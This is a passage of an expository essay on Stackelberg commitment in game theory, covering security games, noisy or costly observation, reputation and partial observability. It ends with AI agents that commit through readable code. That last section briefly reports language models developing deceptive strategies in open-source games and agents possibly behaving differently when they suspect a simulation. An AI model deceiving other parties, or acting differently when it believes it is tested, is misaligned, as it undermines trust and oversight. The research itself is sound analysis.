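If the defender covers the first schedule with probability *c*, the attacker expects 1 − 2*c* from target 1, twice that from target 2 and three times that from target 3. He prefers target 3 to target 2 when *c* is below one half, and target 1 to target 2 when *c* is above it. When *c* is one half, all three are worth 0 to him, and in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium he attacks target 2, which gives the defender 50. But no change in *c* can make target 2 his only best choice, and a small change in either direction leaves her with about 0. The best she can secure is about 8.8, by setting *c* just over 9/14 so that he attacks target 4.

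Guo and colleagues generated random security games in ten settings with 400 to 800 targets. In 18 to 38 per cent of the games, depending on the setting, the defender's payoff in the strong Stackelberg equilibrium was higher than she could guarantee by playing its strategy or a slight variation of it. The theorem about generic games does not rule this out. A few payoffs per target determine every cell of a security game's payoff table, so choosing those payoffs at random does not make the table generic.

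The problem disappears if a resource that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, provided the attacked target has some coverage. The defender can then cover that target slightly less without changing the coverage of the others, which makes it the attacker's only best choice. Korzhyk and colleagues had already shown that the same subset condition makes every Stackelberg strategy for the defender a Nash strategy too.

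Their proof first shows that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. To show this, they turn the game into a zero-sum one by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's and reweighting the attack probabilities so that her incentives stay the same. If a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could cover all his favourite targets slightly more while keeping them tied as his favourites, because the condition lets her set the coverage of each target separately. She would be better off whichever of them he attacked, so the original strategy could not have been optimal.

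Conitzer therefore calls Stackelberg strategies, in a sense, a refinement of the defender's Nash strategies in these games. Game theorists normally use "refinement" for a concept that keeps only some of the Nash equilibria, such as subgame perfection. Here it applies only to the defender's strategies. The attacker may respond differently under commitment than in a Nash equilibrium, so the defender's payoff can differ too, much as the inspector got −2 or −1/10 from the same inspection probability.

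Without the condition, the inclusion can fail. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game in which the leader has one resource and two schedules. The first schedule covers targets 1 and 2, and the second covers two targets that the attacker never wants to attack. A leader who can commit uses the first schedule only half the time, because using it more would make the attacker switch from target 1 to target 2. She gets 9.5. In simultaneous play, she has no reason to protect targets that nobody attacks, so she always uses the first schedule. The attacker then chooses target 2, and she gets −2.

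Such failures were uncommon in their simulations, which used 1,000 random games with ten targets for each setting. With a single attack, fewer than 6 per cent of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not a Nash strategy. The share was much higher when the attacker could hit two or three targets at once, even if each resource covered a single target. In one of their examples with two attacks, the defender loses 10 if target 1 is attacked while covered and 11 if it is attacked while uncovered. For each of the other two targets, those losses are 0 and 3. As leader, she covers target 1 two thirds of the time to keep the attacker away from it, and loses 5. In the Nash equilibrium, her coverage cannot influence him, so she uses it where it reduces her losses more. He always attacks target 1, and she loses 12.5.

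### More than one follower

With three or more players, most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions no longer hold. The followers play a game among themselves after the leader commits, and this game may have several equilibria.

Suppose a guard watches one of two doors while two thieves, who cannot communicate, each choose a door. The thieves succeed if both choose the door she is not watching, in which case she gets −1 and each thief gets 1. Otherwise everyone gets 0. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities with which the thieves choose the left door. If all three move at once, the guard's best response reduces the thieves' chance of success to the smaller of *ab* and (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The product of these is at most 1/16, so the smaller is at most 1/4. The guard therefore gets at least −1/4 in every Nash equilibrium.

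If she commits to probabilities that the thieves observe, both can choose the door she watches less often. They then succeed at least half the time, so she gets −1/2 at best. This is an equilibrium between the thieves, and each would do strictly worse by switching alone, so she cannot disrupt it by changing her probabilities slightly. It would not be an equilibrium in simultaneous play, because she would respond by watching the door they had both chosen, which commitment prevents her from doing. She avoids this outcome only if the thieves settle on an equilibrium that suits her, which is a much stronger assumption than that one indifferent follower breaks ties in her favour.

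### Two solutions or two games

Conitzer thinks it is more natural to compare a player's payoffs under two solutions of one game than across two different games. His best evidence is the security-game result that one set of strategies contains another. For this to hold, both sets must consist of the same things, here probability distributions over the defender's actions. In the infinite tree, each distribution is a single opening move, so a theorist has to translate the moves back into distributions before stating the result, which Conitzer calls "very cumbersome". A common set of strategies also suits a defender who does not know whether the attacker will observe her, since she has to choose one strategy for both cases.

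The payoff comparisons give Conitzer's case less support. Von Stengel and Zamir compare two games and still state their main result in a sentence. Economists compare duopolies with and without a leader in the same way. Comparing two games also suits the question of whether commitment can hurt. That question amounts to whether a player should accept an offer of the power to commit, which is a choice between two situations with different rules.

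The lower end of the payoff interval also comes more naturally from the game tree, where different subgame perfect equilibria can break ties differently. Strong Stackelberg equilibrium by definition breaks ties in the leader's favor, so it gives only the upper end. Conitzer could define a pessimistic version directly on the payoff table, but that would require a second tie-breaking rule.

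## Whether a mixed commitment can bind and be observed, by people or by AI agents

Conitzer's two conditions are that the leader cannot back out and that the follower sees her commitment before he moves. Both are harder to meet when the commitment is a set of probabilities, because the leader has to stick to a random draw even if she dislikes the result, and the follower has to learn the probabilities, which no single action reveals.

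### The temptation to override the draw

Suppose the leader in the example game has committed to playing D with probability 0.501, and the follower has settled on R. The leader now gets 3 from U and only 2 from D, so she wants to play U even when her draw comes up D. Doing so every time would raise her expected payoff from 2.499 to 3. A player who mixes in a Nash equilibrium has no reason to override her draw, because she mixes only between actions that are equally good for her. In the simultaneous inspection game, for instance, the inspector expects −2 whether she inspects or not.

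A leader who tosses a coin in private and then chooses her action has committed to nothing, because she can ignore the result. Something has to carry out the draw for her or penalize her for ignoring it. Penalties are difficult because a single action that the mixture allows can't prove a breach. Playing U after committing to D clearly breaks the commitment, but if she committed to playing D only about half the time, she may have played U because she drew it.

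The same temptation helps explain why Conitzer concedes that these strategies may be easiest to justify epistemically through the game tree. U is always better than D in the payoff table, so no belief about the follower could lead a rational row player to choose D or a mixture that includes it. In the infinite tree, the leader can justify choosing a probability of one half by believing that the follower will respond with R.

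### Seeing an action through noise

Economists first studied imperfect observation for commitments to a single action. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the second mover sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example by computer. The payoffs in Bagwell's example differ from those in the example game here, but the players' incentives are identical, so the equilibria are the same.

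Suppose the leader irrevocably picks U or D, and the follower sees a signal of her choice that is right 99 per cent of the time. If he expected her to play D for certain, he would treat a signal of U as an error and still play R. She could then switch to U and get 3, so her playing D for certain cannot be an equilibrium. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is (U, L), the same as if he had seen no signal.

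Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader plays D with probability 0.99, and the follower plays R whenever the signal is D. Because the leader rarely plays U, a signal of U is as likely to be wrong as right. The follower is therefore indifferent between L and R after that signal, and plays L about 51 per cent of the time. This makes the leader indifferent between U and D, with an expected payoff of about 1.99. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time.

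In a third equilibrium, she plays D only 1 per cent of the time and gets little more than 1. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore needed a theory of equilibrium selection, and used one that selects the equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had reached a related result for more players. For almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

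In the example, these results restore the payoff of 2 from committing to an action, but not the 2.5 from committing to a distribution. The leader in the noisy game mixes because she is indifferent between her actions, as in any Nash equilibrium, so nothing needs to bind her to the action she draws.

A small cost of observing the leader's action can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when the follower must pay such a cost, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games, including von Stackelberg's duopoly, are the same as if he could not observe the action. If he already knows what the leader will do, he has no reason to pay to check, and she then has no reason to keep her commitment. The example game is less fragile. If looking costs *c*, with *c* below one half, the game has an equilibrium in which the leader plays D with probability 1 − *c* and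 the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays R. The leader still gets 2.

### Learning a distribution from a record

Conitzer (2016) explains in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that the usual defence of mixed commitment in security games is reputation. The defender acts every day, while the attacker can watch for a long time before acting once. If the defender kept overriding her draws, attackers would see this in the record and respond. In the example game, overriding a draw of D gains the leader one unit immediately, but she would lose about 1.5 in every later round if followers stopped believing her.

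Reputation thus makes the commitment binding only to the extent that followers can infer the leader's strategy from her past actions. In *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, Muthukumar and Sahai (2019) study a follower who sees a limited number of independent draws from that strategy and best-responds to their frequencies. Unlike Bagwell's follower, he does not know the leader's payoffs, so he cannot disregard what he sees by working out what she would want to do. Muthukumar and Sahai also assume he believes she will stick to some distribution, and they examine only how well he can learn which one.

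Suppose the follower in the example game has seen either 100 or 10,000 draws, and plays R if at least half of them were D. The table gives the leader's expected payoff on the next play.

| Leader's probability of U | After 100 draws | After 10,000 draws | Follower knows the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 2.50 |
| 0.49 | 1.73 | 2.45 | 2.49 |
| 0.40 | 2.37 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 0 (always D) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

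With 100 draws, a leader who plays U with probability 0.49 does worse than one who always plays D. She plays D with probability 0.51, but in about 38 per cent of records of 100 draws, D comes up fewer than 50 times and the follower plays L. A leader who plays U with probability 0.40 rarely produces such a record and earns 2.37, which is close to the best possible with 100 draws.

In the first row, the leader's payoff falls as the number of draws grows. When she commits to exactly one half, the observed frequency falls on the wrong side about half the time however long the record is, so her payoff approaches 1.5 instead of 2.5. Muthukumar and Sahai prove a general version for games in which the leader has two actions. If her optimal commitment is mixed and her payoff jumps at that point, she earns strictly less than the commitment's nominal value even as the number of draws grows without limit.

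They fix this by moving the commitment slightly into the region where the follower prefers the desired reply, and moving it less as the record of draws grows. The leader's loss then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws. In their simulations of random security games with five targets, these adjusted commitments did much better on average than the exact Stackelberg strategy. They also prove that a leader can gain little by misleading a well-informed follower. Zero-sum games need no adjustment, because any mistake the follower makes helps the leader.

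The follower might instead see the exact distribution or nothing at all. In *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) consider a leader who knows only the probability that he sees it. In the example game, she can still commit to playing U half the time if that probability is at least one quarter, because playing U for certain would gain her 0.5 when he does not see her choice and lose her 1.5 when he does.

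In their example, the leader has two equally good commitments, one putting probability 8/9 on the first action and the other putting 8/9 on the second. If she always chose the first commitment, a follower who could not see her choice would guess it. She could then switch to the second, which does just as well when he sees it and better when he does not. When he sees her choice 99 per cent of the time, the only equilibrium has her choosing between the two distributions at random. This differs from playing each action half the time, because a follower who sees her choice learns which distribution she chose. Conitzer's preferred representation cannot express this strategy, since the payoff table contains only distributions over actions. The infinite tree can, although the algorithm that finds the strategy solves a series of ordinary Stackelberg problems on tables.

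### When only some actions look different

A guard may stand at a visible post or at one of two hidden ones. Observers can learn how often she is visible, but not how she divides her time between the hidden posts. Conitzer's paper on partial commitment models this by grouping the leader's actions that observers cannot tell apart. The leader can build a reputation for how often she plays each group, but not for how often she plays each action within it.

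A pair of strategies is then believable if the follower is playing a best response and each action the leader uses is at least as good for her as any other in its group. The pair can be believable even if she would prefer an action in another group, because the follower would notice if she switched to it. The believable pair that gives her the highest payoff is a Stackelberg equilibrium with limited observation. Conitzer illustrates it with this game, in which the leader's payoff is listed first.

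| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **b** | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **c** | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **d** | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

Action *a* is always best for the leader, so simultaneous play leads to (*a*, B) and gives her 2. With full commitment, she plays *a* and *b* half the time each, the follower answers with A, and she gets 6.5. If *a* looks like *b* and *c* looks like *d*, nobody would believe that she ever plays *b*, because she could play *a* instead without anyone noticing. Her best believable strategy is then to play *a* and *d* half the time each, while the follower mixes equally between A and B, which gives her 3.5.

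This definition gives the Nash equilibrium that is best for the leader if all actions look the same, and the strong Stackelberg equilibrium if they all look different. Conitzer also considers a version in which a trusted mediator privately recommends an action to each player and afterwards reveals what it recommended to the leader. That version gives the leader her best correlated equilibrium when all actions look the same and her ordinary Stackelberg payoff when they are all distinct. The problem is NP-hard without a mediator, even if every group contains only two actions, but a single linear program solves it when there is one. This is the merged program for Stackelberg strategies with the leader's inequalities added back only for switches within a group.

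Conitzer used this program on random games, generating 1,000 for each setting. Most of the gain from full commitment appeared as soon as the leader's actions formed two groups instead of one. This is encouraging for a leader whose behaviour is only partly visible, but the games all had uniformly random payoffs. Conitzer also constructed games in which making any two actions look alike destroys almost all the value of commitment, and others in which any distinction between actions provides almost all of it.

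This family of solutions gives some new support to Conitzer's case for a separate concept, since a single definition applied to one payoff table covers Nash, correlated and Stackelberg solutions. The critic can reply that the groups describe what the follower observes, which is the kind of fact a game tree represents.

In Conitzer's model, more visibility never hurts the leader, because it only removes constraints and she always gets the best believable outcome. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) drops the assumption that she always gets that outcome. The leader must first commit to one of several sets of actions, and then both players move at once. In one duopoly example, she can commit to producing either within a narrow range of quantities or outside it. The second option may lead to a bad equilibrium, so she chooses the first and earns about 0.08,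 compared with 0.12 if neither firm could commit.

### Programs that others can read

The Synthese paper does not discuss AI agents. In the later *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), Conitzer and Oesterheld consider agents that can read each other's source code before they act, which people cannot do with each other's minds.

Readable code could replace a long record of past play as the way a follower observes a mixed commitment. Suppose the leader hands her decision to a program that plays D whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.501. A follower who reads the code learns the exact probability, so the leader no longer needs a wide margin for sampling error. The program also makes the draw without the leader's involvement, which removes her temptation to override it.

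This works only if the code the follower reads is the code that runs, and he cannot verify that by reading it. The follower must also be unable to predict the random numbers. Otherwise he knows the action in advance, and the leader's payoff drops to about 1.5, as it does when she tosses a coin openly before committing. The leader must not be able to choose the numbers either, because she would choose ones that produce U.

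Many AI agents also have no rule that others can read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of parameters that other agents cannot interpret. They instead have agents write their strategies as source code, which a language model interprets approximately. Their definition allows a program to specify probabilities over actions, so a program can express a mixed commitment. But readable programs can still mislead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit programs to play against each other, and deceptive strategies emerged alongside cooperative ones.

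A follower could also run the leader's program many times instead of reading it. This brings back the sampling problem, although 10,000 runs of a program may be much easier to get than 10,000 days of patrols. The runs are informative only if the program behaves the same way in a test as in the real game. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss agents that cannot tell whether they are in a simulation and may behave well because the simulated copy's actions could affect their real payoff.

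Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a use of code that comes close to Stackelberg commitment. In a disarmament game, players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. If the players can give up particular mixed strategies, they can always reach cooperation this way. Conitzer and Oesterheld think this is more natural for AI, because agents could commit lines of code that rule those strategies out. A leader who ruled out every mixed strategy but one would have made the commitment that the Synthese paper assumes.

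### When both agents commit

In a program game, both players submit programs at the same time, and each program can condition its action on the other's code. A Stackelberg leader's program, by contrast, would ignore the follower's program, and the follower would respond to the leader's. The simplest example of a program game uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each submits a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, both cooperate, and neither gains by submitting something else. Because this fails if the programs differ at all, researchers have designed more robust programs. One cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action.

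In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program only a belief about its opponent's code and vary how much it can see. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater. Their programs return a single action, so the results are evidence about conditional commitments and do not test whether an agent can commit to a mixture.

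Mutual commitment does not single out the Stackelberg outcome. In the example game, program equilibria can support any split in which the follower plays R, the leader gets between 2 and 2.5, and the follower gets the rest of the 3 units. The Stackelberg outcome gives the leader 2.5, the most in this range. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that each player may choose a program from an equilibrium that slightly favours it, and that the two programs may then not form an equilibrium together.

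Suppose the leader locks in a program that plays D with probability 0.501. At the same time, the follower locks in one that plays R only if the leader is certain to play D, and otherwise plays L. The follower's program therefore plays L, and each player's expected payoff is 0.499. If neither could commit, each would have received 1.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), includes this danger in a model of negotiation between AI agents. One agent might irrevocably commit to demanding 50 per cent of a resource while the other commits to demanding 70 per cent, perhaps because news of a commitment takes time to arrive. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents reach an equilibrium. He lists tools for verifying commitments among the capabilities they might still have to develop.

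In this model an agent can also close the channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments. The follower in the example game gains from this if the leader knows before committing that he will not see her commitment. She then plays U and he plays L, which gives him 1 instead of the roughly 0.5 he gets when he sees her mixed commitment. If she has already locked in her probabilities, closing the channel gains him nothing.
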